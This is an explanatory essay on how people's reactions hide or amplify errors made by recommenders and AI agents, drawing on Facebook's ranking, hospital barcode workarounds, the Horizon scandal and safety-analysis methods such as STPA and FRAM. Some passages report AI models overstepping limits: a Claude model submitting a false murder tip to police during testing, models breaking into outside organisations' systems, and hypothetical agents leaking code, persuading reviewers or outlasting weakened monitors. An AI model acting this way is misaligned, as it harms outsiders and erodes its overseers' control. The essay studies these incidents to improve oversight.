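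Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while BuzzFeed's videos and self-care articles struggled. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement and that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

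This is good evidence that creators felt pressure to change, but weaker evidence of how much they changed. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own work, and it is more comfortable to blame an algorithm than to admit you made a choice. BuzzFeed was losing traffic and had a commercial reason to complain. One study found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but it began counting in autumn 2017, before the ranking change and during a bitter dispute over Catalonia. Comparing the same parties' posts on Facebook and elsewhere, before and after the change, would be a much stronger test.

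Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a separate study of local US parties. The study found that Republican groups gained an advantage even though Democratic groups posted more often. The researchers said they couldn't establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

Facebook denied that it had caused political division. In *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson told Fox Business that some divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. The company also said meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any such system, and that a team was working to limit this.

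The point about history is fair, but publishers and parties could have made their posts angrier in response to the ranking even if national divisions had other causes. The company's own research gives some support to its defence of the change, since it found that posts from close friends were more trustworthy and that users found them more meaningful. But the same research concluded that the harm from the weight on comments and reshares was greater than this benefit.

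Facebook's ranking had favoured posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Staff found in tests that removing this boost from posts about politics and health helped to reduce false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. According to the documents, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it more widely if that would reduce engagement.

Platforms usually test a new ranking on a small share of their users, and such a test can easily miss how creators will react. A publisher has little to gain from pleasing so few users, so it keeps making the same things, and the test measures only the audience's response. Creators adapt after the launch, when every user has the new ranking and no comparison group remains.

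Creators can also reduce an error. Dolan (2026), in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*, describes research in which people who received down-votes posted more often but softened their tone. Creators' output depends on what the system rewards or penalises, and Facebook's points system counted an angry comment as a success.

### How much do users' own preferences explain?

A serious objection is that recommenders may mostly give people what they already want. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a YouTube experiment in which recommendations could add to political polarisation, but mainly through users' own preferences. Studies of YouTube and Google's search engine have found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only material that matches their views. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, showed some users the newest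 posts first. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason why in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and compared people who switched feeds with people who kept the one they had.

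Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative on current issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect. Neither move changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

The difference probably arose because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts. Among users who began with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who were moved to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following such accounts after the algorithm is turned off, so their feeds don't return to what they were.

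The individual effects are small, although a measure that combines all the political questions gives a firmer result. The algorithm was X's default, so the quarter of users who began with the chronological feed were probably unusual, which could explain some of the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat the ability to turn a system off as a complete safeguard. For example, someone whose AI agent has signed her up for newsletters or repeat orders will keep receiving them after she stops using the agent.

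Other experiments have kept the algorithm but changed what it promotes. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's X feeds, which affected how they felt about the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users. One of them promoted posts that an AI model had classified as challenging political stereotypes. Overall, the rankings reduced polarisation without lowering engagement. If that holds at full scale, platforms have less reason to fear such changes than Zuckerberg had in 2020. But creators had no reason to adapt to rankings that reached so few users, and the result may change once they adapt.

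Preferences and ranking can therefore both be part of the explanation. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking that was both tailored to people's views and designed to reward engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme material. A recommender's small error can keep attracting clicks because it appeals to a taste somebody already had.

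### Whether a recommendation error grows or fades

Suppose an AI shopping agent overrates a mediocre kettle. If it shows each customer five kettles with honest reviews, many will buy a different one, and the error will probably fade as sales figures come to reflect quality, though some people will have bought the mediocre kettle by then. If the agent underrates a good kettle instead, the manufacturer will probably complain, and the correction may come sooner.

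The error is more likely to grow if the agent buys the kettle without showing alternatives and then learns from its own purchases. It treats each purchase as a reason to buy the same kettle again, even though the purchases don't show which customers would have preferred another one. Returns and bad reviews could still correct the error, but only if the agent learns from them too.

Manufacturers can make the error last longer. If they notice that the agent favours kettles with long descriptions, they will write longer descriptions, and some may spend less on the kettles. Fixing the agent's rule removes the reward for long descriptions, but it doesn't bring back a better kettle that a competitor has stopped making. An analyst should track which products are on sale as well as which ones people choose, starting before the agent is deployed.

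## Finding errors that people's responses hide

An AI shopping agent's bad choices leave some trace in returns and reviews. Other errors never reach the records because somebody deals with them first. Suppose an insurer's AI agent makes 1,000 decisions a week and gets 40 of them wrong. Staff notice 30 of the errors and fix them without logging them, so the error log contains only 10. A manager who reads the log thinks the agent is 99% accurate, when it is 96% accurate.

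She then cuts the staff, and those who remain have time to fix only 10 errors a week. The log now contains 30 errors, three times as many as before, although the agent has not changed. If the vendor happened to update the software that month, she will probably blame the update.

| Situation | Wrong decisions | Staff quietly fix | Customers lose out in silence | Errors in the log | Customers harmed |
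|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After the staff cut | 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Agent gets worse, staff work harder | 80 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Staff fix nothing, most customers don't complain | 40 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

In three of these four situations the log contains 10 errors, yet the number of wrong decisions ranges from 40 to 80 and the number of harmed customers from 10 to 40. In general:

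errors in the log = actual errors × (1 − hidden share)

The log supplies one number and the equation has two unknowns, so nobody can work out the agent's error rate from the log alone.

People can hide an error in four main ways:

- **Silent repair.** Someone fixes the error and doesn't record it.
- **Workaround.** Someone satisfies the software by a route that skips the step the software was meant to enforce.
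- **Bearing the loss.** The person on the receiving end pays, waits or leaves.
- **Treatment that changes the outcome.** Someone acts on a prediction, and the action alters the result that would have shown whether the prediction was right.

A log can also show no errors because users approve whatever the agent proposes. Nobody has noticed the errors then, but the audits at the end of this section can also find them.

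### Repairs that nobody writes down

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed how 26 nurses at nine hospitals responded when supplies were missing or information was incomplete. About nine times out of ten, the nurses got what they needed for the patient in front of them and did nothing further. A nurse can solve her problem in two minutes by borrowing clean sheets from the next ward. Reporting the shortage might take ten, and she may never hear what came of it.

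People can also decide that what they fixed wasn't an error. The review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* mentions a study of nurses who avoided reporting errors by redefining them. Staff who work with an AI agent could easily do the same. Someone who corrects the agent's draft letters all day probably thinks of this as editing and, if asked, would honestly say that she has seen few errors.

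People who fix errors without reporting them can hide a large share of those errors for years. In 1992, London's ambulance service discovered how much its staff had been correcting only after it took away their ability to make corrections.

### Barcodes on the medicine cart

Many hospitals ask nurses to scan the barcodes on a drug's packet and the patient's wristband before giving the drug. Software compares the scans with the prescription and warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose, route or time is wrong. The software uses fixed rules, not AI, but it resembles the approval steps that companies now build around AI agents.

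*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes how nurses used these systems at five American hospitals. The researchers shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed the software's logs, and found 15 types of workaround. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to the medicine cart, the scanner or a door frame and scanned those. Others scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them round together.

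A nurse who scans a copy of a patient's barcode on the cart creates a record that she identified the right patient at the right time. If she then walks into the wrong room, the log still shows a correct check. If she had skipped the scan, the log would at least have a gap that someone could find.

According to the logs, nurses overrode the software's warnings for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the drugs they charted. These figures don't include scans of copied barcodes, another kind of departure from procedure, because those scans produce no warning to override.

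Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 causes, most of them mundane, such as soaked, chewed or missing wristbands, smudged or torn drug labels, dead batteries and lost wireless connections. A later review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, lists similar problems. Telling nurses to follow the procedure would not fix these problems, and a nurse with a patient in pain can't wait for a new battery.

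In a study of bar code-assisted medication administration in the Netherlands, van der Veen and colleagues found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when a nurse had used a workaround. Busy shifts may produce both workarounds and errors, so this result, published in 2018, doesn't prove that workarounds cause errors. The data came from four hospitals between 2014 and 2016 and were collected by disguised observation, in which an observer accompanies nurses on their rounds without telling them exactly what she is recording. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* sets out the study's plan, and *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* uses the same data.

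The same thing can happen wherever an AI agent makes a person confirm something before it continues. If the clinic's agent won't book an appointment until a receptionist ticks "identity checked", and the date-of-birth field keeps crashing, she will tick the box anyway. The log will then contain hundreds of identity checks that nobody did.

### Horizon and the postmasters who paid

When people bear the loss themselves, the records can look accurate while the harm continues. In 1999 the Post Office, which runs Britain's network of post offices, began installing accounting software called Horizon. Independent contractors, known as postmasters or sub-postmasters, ran most of the branches. Horizon was ordinary software with ordinary bugs, so the case is little evidence of how often AI agents err. But it is the best-documented example of an organisation that made people pay for a computer's mistakes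 and so hid the mistakes.

According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses and gains. The Post Office still maintained for years that Horizon's data were always accurate, and it held postmasters liable for any shortfall the system showed.

Suppose Horizon wrongly reported that a branch was £5,000 short. If the postmaster paid in £5,000 of her own, the accounts balanced, and the Post Office's books looked the same as if she had lost the money and repaid it. The sums were often tens of thousands of pounds, as the BBC reports, and some postmasters spent their life savings. Leanne Young, who ran a branch in Bristol, had to sell her home, as did her parents.

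The Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters over apparent shortfalls. Those who got their branches back usually did so by accepting liability. Others paid until they could no longer afford to, then resigned. A resignation and a settled debt would have suggested to anyone who relied on the records that the Post Office had dealt with a careless postmaster.

Prosecutions made the false record more convincing. Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office brought its own criminal cases in England and Wales using Horizon's figures, and prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought others. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people. It has little doubt that many defendants' lawyers advised them to admit false accounting, since a conviction for theft would probably have meant prison. An innocent person could therefore have reason to plead guilty,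 and each guilty plea seemed to confirm that the loss was real.

Checking Horizon against court results would have been badly misleading, because the courts relied on Horizon's data and so were not an independent test of it. The inquiry has evidence of 50 to 60 people who were prosecuted but not convicted, though there may have been more. With 1,000 convictions, that would make Horizon look right about 95% of the time.

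Besides payment and prosecution, the Post Office's response to complaints helped hide the fault. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as Horizon arrived, and members of Parliament later took up their cause, but the Post Office rejected their explanation. A lawsuit by about 555 claimants, which ended in 2019, finally established in court that they were right. About 10,000 claimants are now eligible for compensation. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry could not establish the connection but considers it a real possibility.

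A count of unexplained surpluses might have raised doubts about Horizon much sooner. Its bugs could create surpluses as well as shortfalls, and theft doesn't produce a surplus. Miscounting cash can, so a few surpluses would prove nothing, but a cluster of them after a software update would be hard to blame on dishonest staff. The count could still be too low if postmasters kept surplus cash aside to cover the next shortfall.

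An employer could recreate the problem by letting an AI agent check expense claims and deduct rejected items from people's pay. Most employees would accept a wrong deduction of £12 because appealing would take time worth more than that. The employer might then take the low appeal rate as evidence that the agent is accurate.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Doctors can make a prediction of death come true by withdrawing treatment, as in the example from Fybish and Susnjak's review. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proved that a model can harm patients in this way and still pass a standard test of accuracy.

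In an invented example, a hospital gives all its patients with a certain cancer a demanding treatment. Of 100 patients a model rates as high-risk, 40 die within a year, compared with 20 of the 100 it rates as low-risk. Doctors then start using the model and stop giving high-risk patients the treatment because they think it would achieve little, and 70 of those patients die. Low-risk patients still get the treatment, and 20 die.

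The usual test measures discrimination, or how well a model separates patients who die from those who survive. The score is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, counting a tie as half. It has improved from 62% before the hospital used the model to 75% now, even though thirty more people have died.

A calibration check would reveal that something had changed. If a model is well calibrated, about 40% of patients with a predicted 40% risk of death will die. In the example, 70% did. But if the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the model will correctly predict a 70% risk for these patients. The check will then no longer reveal the problem, even though the patients still go without treatment.

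Van Amsterdam and colleagues also showed that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it is useless for choosing treatment, because using it has not changed the outcomes. Hospitals that treat steady calibration as success may therefore favor models that have no effect on outcomes.

When people act on a correct prediction, they can make it look wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital, and 40 of them would do so without help. Nurses visit them at home, and only 15 return. If 15 of 100 unflagged patients also return, the model appears unable to identify patients at higher risk. If a manager then retires the model, the visits will stop and the 25 returns they had prevented will no longer be avoided. Retraining the model on the new records could have the same effect, because in those records the flagged patients return no more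 often than the others.

Doctors faced this problem before they had software to advise them. Elmer and colleagues (2016) studied decisions to withdraw life support within three days of a cardiac arrest because the patient seemed unlikely to recover. They estimated that about 2,300 more Americans might survive each year without such early withdrawals. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on comparing these patients with similar ones who continued to receive support. However, nobody can check an individual prediction once the patient has died.

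The mathematics also applies to an AI agent that acts on its own predictions, such as one that decides which patients a clinic should call back. A randomized comparison would help the clinic more than further accuracy tests, which won't solve the problem. The clinic could act on the agent's predictions for some randomly chosen patients, treat the others as usual, and compare how the two groups fare. Where withholding a prediction would be unethical, the clinic can at least record which patients received help because of one.

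### A false tip in the spam records

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages, and one of those pages was on the police department's site for unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

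Claude's false tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide detectives. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned about it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and then found it in the site's records. Anthropic had discovered it on 28 September, ten weeks after Claude sent it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

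Filing the tip as spam limited the harm, because no detective spent time on it and no family heard of a false lead. But it also hid the error from the people most likely to notice it. A detective who tried to contact the supposed witness might have learned within days that there wasn't one. Instead, Claude could have sent more false tips all summer without anyone in Philadelphia knowing.

This is only partly a case of human masking, since a filter may have sent the tip to spam automatically. Staff then left it unread, as most people sensibly do with spam. The police haven't explained why the tip went to spam, so there is no reason to assume that the next one would. If false tips became common and staff made the filter stricter, they might also lose tips from real witnesses.

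Anthropic had the records of Claude's actions and the police had the tip, but neither had an obvious reason to look for an error. Passi and Singh argue that the builders and deployers of AI agents should share responsibility for oversight instead of leaving it to individual users. The Philadelphia police were not users, and people in their position depend on the agent's owner to search its records and share the findings.

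### Why people's adjustments also keep systems safe

Resilience engineering studies how organisations keep working when conditions differ from the plan. Its leading researchers would object to treating every unrecorded repair as a defect. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain faults but keep running because the people in them keep adjusting. Erik Hollnagel argued in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) that the same everyday adjustments explain why work usually goes well and why it occasionally goes wrong, so an organisation that studies only its failures misses most of what keeps it safe.

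Trade unions have long exploited this fact. When staff "work to rule", following every written procedure and doing nothing more, trains run late and queues grow. A manager who banned workarounds to get cleaner data might cause the same disruption. In the insurer's case, stopping the 30 quiet repairs would make the log accurate but would also harm 30 more customers each week.

The objection is a strong reason not to ban repairs, but it gives little reason not to count them. David Woods, another founder of the field, has himself described how adaptation runs out. In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (2011), he and Matthieu Branlat described a pattern called "decompensation," in which people or controllers compensate for a growing problem until they have no capacity left and the system suddenly fails.

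Suppose the insurer's staff can fix at most 70 errors a week. As the agent's errors rise from 40 to 80 a week, the staff fix more of them and the number of logged errors stays at 10. When the agent makes 90 errors, the log rises to 20, and at 100 it reaches 30. The manager sees a sudden failure, although the agent has been getting steadily worse for months. If she had tracked repairs, she would have seen them rise from 30 to 70 and had time to act.

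The same repair can therefore reduce the harm from an error and also hide the error. A receptionist who moves a double-booked patient reduces the harm, but she also hides the error if she doesn't make a note of it. The postmasters' payments hid Horizon's errors without reducing any harm, because the losses weren't real until someone paid for them, so the resilience argument doesn't justify that kind of response.

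Organizations can let staff repair an agent's errors and still find those errors if each repair is easy to record. If a repair takes one minute and reporting it takes ten, 30 repairs a week would mean five hours of reporting, and staff will skip it. A single button that marks an agent's output as "corrected" takes seconds to use, and an analyst can follow up on a few of the cases later.

### Audits that bring hidden errors to light

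Each audit finds some hidden errors and misses others, so the choice depends on how people are likely to be hiding them.

| Audit | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the agent's first output with the final version | Silent repairs | Repairs by telephone or on paper |
| Recheck a random sample against the original evidence | Errors that nobody noticed or reported | Rare errors |
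| Watch people at work | Workarounds that create normal-looking records | Things people avoid doing while someone watches |
| Contact people who didn't complain, including those who left | Losses that people bore in silence | Losses they don't know about |
| Read a sample of spam, overrides and complaints closed as "user error" | Errors that a filter or a member of staff dismissed | Errors that never entered the system |
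| Search the agent's own records for actions that affect outsiders | False tips, unwanted orders and messages | Actions that nobody thought to search for |
| Compare days with full and reduced staffing | How much staff normally repair | Causes that change with staffing, such as holiday demand |
| Use predictions for a random group only | Predictions that change their own outcomes | Rare or slow effects |

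Reviewers should check a random sample of decisions against the evidence the agent had, such as the original claim form, rather than against the final record, which staff may already have corrected. If they check 200 decisions and find 8 wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 4%, and the true rate probably lies between 2% and 8%. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject the 1% that the insurer's manager read from her log.

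Reviewers miss errors too. Two people can estimate how many by checking the same decisions separately and comparing what they find, a method biologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 16, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 16 / 8 = 40. Together they found 28, so both missed about 12. The method assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more likely to be found by the other. But both will tend to spot the obvious errors, which makes the estimate too low.

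A random sample of an agent's records will probably miss very rare errors. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs of its models and found three incidents in which a model had broken into another organisation's systems (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). If each incident took place in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. To find errors this rare, the agent's owner has to search all the records for particular kinds of action, such as submitting a form to an outside website.

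Comparing periods with different staff takes little effort because staffing already varies. If more errors always appear in the insurer's log when two experienced clerks are on holiday, those clerks are probably fixing errors that nobody records. Asking them may be even quicker, provided they don't fear the consequences of answering.

Any audit that involves people can miss workarounds they expect to be punished for. A nurse who expects a reprimand for a copied barcode will peel it off the cart before the observer arrives. American aviation addresses this problem with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and controllers can report mistakes in confidence, and the regulator generally won't penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. The number of reports doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, because people choose what to send.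 But a report can describe a workaround that no log would contain, which helps an analyst decide where to look.

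## Writing human responses into a threat model

An audit shows how people have reacted to an AI agent, but a threat model must also describe how they might react next, in enough detail to act on. Analysts can borrow from several established methods, but none traces an agent's mistake all the way through people's reactions and back to the agent.

Suppose a home-care company uses an AI agent to schedule 2,000 visits a day to people who need help with washing, meals or medicines. The agent marks a visit as done when the carer's phone reaches the next address on her list. At 7 a.m. one Monday, faulty location data make 20 carers appear to have moved on before they have arrived. The agent marks those visits as done and removes them from the carers' phones, so nobody makes the visits.

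When a family rings the office about a missed visit, a coordinator phones a nearby carer and sends her to the person who was missed. To fit this in, the carer skips the next client on her own list, meaning to go back later. When her phone reaches the address after the skipped one, the agent marks the skipped visit as done and removes it too, so the coordinator's repair causes another missed visit.

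### STPA and unsafe instructions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering that analysts have used on aircraft, railways and cars. It assumes that accidents can happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out its four stages:

- **Losses and hazards.** A loss is a harm that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a diabetic client going without insulin. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here, the hazard is that a client still needs a visit but the schedule shows she has had it.
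- **Control structure.** The analyst draws who directs whom and what information comes back. The agent directs the carers, the coordinators can override it, and phone locations and families' calls provide feedback.
- **Unsafe control actions.** For each instruction, the analyst considers what happens if somebody doesn't give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or applies it for the wrong duration.
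- **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why someone would take the unsafe action, or why a safe action would fail.

An analyst would find the home-care loop by applying the third stage to the instruction to divert a carer. Without a diversion, the missed client gets no help. If the diverted carer has a full round, another client misses a visit. A late diversion may reach a client after her insulin was due, and a long one may keep the carer from finishing her round.

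STPA can include human reactions because it treats people as controllers who act on beliefs and under pressure. Mylius applied it to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, where the danger was that the agent would leak the company's code. In one of his loss scenarios, staff detect a leak but delay the shutdown because they are under pressure to finish the work. In another, the agent persuades a human reviewer to trust it. By contrast, he found that leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic way of finding hazards.

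The result depends on whom the analyst includes in the control structure. The families in the home-care case don't work for the company, so an engineer could easily leave them out. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues addressed this in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) by building an STPA with eight people from a Dutch city's staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices, which handle citizens' complaints. The group analyzed fixed-rule software that helps caseworkers decide who can receive welfare benefits. They identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms didn't reveal, including people's inability to contest a wrong decision. The study compared their findings only with the register, so it doesn't show how much the participants would have added to an analysis by experienced safety engineers.

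*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find AI-specific causes at each point in a control structure. It concentrates on a simple arrangement and leaves systems with several agents, or with people and AI sharing control, for later work. The home-care company already has shared control, because the agent and the coordinators direct the same carers.

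STPA also doesn't show how large the problem will get. An analyst could correctly list "coordinator diverts a carer with a full round" without learning whether the company will lose two more visits or two hundred as a result.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

Many harmful reactions involve no unsafe instruction for an analyst to single out. Erik Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) starts from the normal variation in work. An analyst lists the main activities and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, time limits and whatever regulates it. One activity's output may be another's input or resource. The analyst then considers what would happen if several activities varied at once, each within its normal range.

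Home-care visits often run ten minutes over, coordinators often add an extra client, and families often wait before calling. On an icy morning all three happen together, and the company has no slack left, although nobody has done anything unusual.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied both methods to an AI coding agent at a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. With STPA they found, for example, that an order to stop the agent could come too late because approval takes time or a warning sits in a queue. With FRAM they found four ways in which well-designed safeguards could weaken:

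- Staff grant more exceptions, delete alerts that never find anything and keep the same review rules while the agent's output grows. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard at once.
- The company upgrades the model overnight, leaving monitors that suit the old one.
- Code written by the agent fills the codebase until the tests reflect its own habits.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation with its code and end up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code.

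The first and last are second-order human responses. The third is a feedback loop that runs through people's approval of the code. All of them can happen without anyone being careless, so FRAM is a good way to look for the slow adaptation that delivery riders and nurses showed.

Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that any of the four happens in practice. FRAM works best when analysts watch people work, but the team had only descriptions of how the work should be done. The method also assumes that people and machines are trying to do their jobs, so it isn't suited to an agent or a person that deliberately evades a control. An analyst studying gaming needs to start from what people stand to gain.

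### Probabilities that go in one direction

An event tree is a common way to quantify a risk. It starts with one triggering event and branches at each later step, with a probability on every branch. Suppose 75% of the home-care company's missed visits lead to a call, and coordinators divert a carer after 80% of those calls. Staff then cover 60% of the missed visits (0.75 × 0.80), so 12 of the 20 clients get a late visit and 8 get none.

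This leaves out the clients whom the diverted carers skipped. If each diversion causes one more missed visit, the company will have made 30 late visits by the time the reactions stop, and 20 clients will still have had no visit. The tree gave 8 because its branches never return to the start.

Carlucci and colleagues decided against step-by-step probabilities for a different reason. A catastrophic loss of control over AI has no agreed list of steps and no past event to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature. Step-by-step probabilities can work for cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard catalogue of attackers' steps and decades of records. Human reactions to a scheduling agent are somewhere in between, because nobody has catalogued them but a company can count calls and diversions within a few weeks.

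### Lists of risks from AI agents

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security weaknesses, released one for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten entries, two of which are close to the subject here. "Cascading failures" covers false signals that grow as they pass through automated pipelines. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes these failures as errors in one agent that spread across connected workflows. "Human-agent trust exploitation" covers confident explanations that mislead people into approving something harmful.

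The home-care case fits neither, because the error spreads through phone calls and car journeys, and the coordinators rightly disbelieve the agent. A list for security teams understandably concentrates on attackers and over-trusting users, but a company that used it as a complete list of risks would overlook sensible people reacting to an accidental error.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers feedback loops in much more depth. It describes how groups of agents can fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, and lists seven factors that make this more likely. However, it leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. That limit is reasonable for a long report, but it excludes the home-care loop, which needs only one agent.

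Their work is more useful for finding errors that grow without any human reaction. In one experiment, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first the model could answer about 96% of factual questions correctly from the text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. GPT-3.5 is old, so these figures probably don't carry over to current agents.

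Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise state in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that interactions between agents and people are not their main focus. But they identify who can act on each risk, which is worth copying. If the home-care agent belongs to an outside vendor, the coordinator may be the first to see the problem but be unable to change the rule that causes it.

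| Method | What an analyst would find in the home-care case | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Diverting a carer with a full round is unsafe | How many more visits go missing |
| FRAM | Ordinary delays and diversions can combine on a bad day | The size of the effect, and deliberate gaming |
| Event tree | 8 of the 20 clients get no visit | The diverted carers' own clients |
| OWASP's agent list | Little, because there is no attacker and nobody trusts the agent too much | Ordinary reactions to a mistake |
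| Hammond and colleagues' risk factors | How feedback loops behave in general | Reactions to a single agent |

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which its drafters assumed would be about 5 to 15 companies. The home-care company wouldn't be one of them, and its software vendor probably wouldn't be either. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

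Companies that sign must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. For each risk, they develop scenarios, model how the harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. According to the glossary, people often use "threat modelling" to mean the same as the chapter's "risk modelling".

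None of these steps includes a separate duty to model how people react to a model's mistakes. The number and detail of the scenarios need only be "appropriate". Harmful manipulation doesn't cover the families who ring the home-care office, because it means strategically distorting what people believe or do, and these families have understood the situation.

A company could still include human reactions in several places. The chapter lists the level of human oversight as a possible source of risk, and chain reactions as something that can make a risk systemic. It suggests monitoring a model after release through user feedback and frequent dialogue with the people affected, among other methods. Most usefully, a signatory must report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety would no longer hold. If that case relies on human reviewers, one such condition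 is that the model's own errors leave them no time to review.

Signatories must also use risk-modelling methods that are at least state of the art, which the chapter defines as going beyond best practice. Regulators could eventually read this as requiring an analysis of human reactions. For now, a provider could probably comply with the European Commission's text without one.

### A complete entry for the home-care agent

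The entry below combines the unsafe diversion from STPA, the bad-day conditions from FRAM, and the loop-gain calculation. In that calculation, the total error is the initial error divided by one minus the gain.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Initial error | The agent marks 20 of 2,000 visits as done when no carer has been |
| Who sees it | Clients and families see that nobody has come; coordinators see a completed visit until someone rings; carers see nothing, because the visit has gone from their phones |
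| Response | Families ring after 75% of missed visits; coordinators divert a carer after 80% of those calls |
| Path back | The carer skips a client, and the agent marks the skipped visit as done when her phone reaches the following address |
| Gain | 0.75 × 0.8 × 1 skipped visit = 0.6 on an ordinary day; 0.75 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.9 when staff are short and each diversion displaces more visits |
| Delay | About two hours from one missed visit to the next |
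| Limit | Visits stop at 10 p.m., which leaves time for seven trips round the loop; the loop can resume the next day if nobody corrects the list |
| Warning sign | Five calls by 9 a.m. about visits that the agent has marked as done, compared with one or two on a normal day; any "done" visit without a note from the carer |
| Stopping action | The duty coordinator stops the agent from closing visits by location, returns every visit without a carer's note to the list, and sends reserve staff instead of diverting carers |

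The 20 errors lead to a total of 50 missed visits with a gain of 0.6 and 200 with a gain of 0.9. A visit counts as missed here if nobody came on time. Coordinators later cover 60% of missed visits, which leaves 20 clients with no visit at a gain of 0.6 and 80 at a gain of 0.9.

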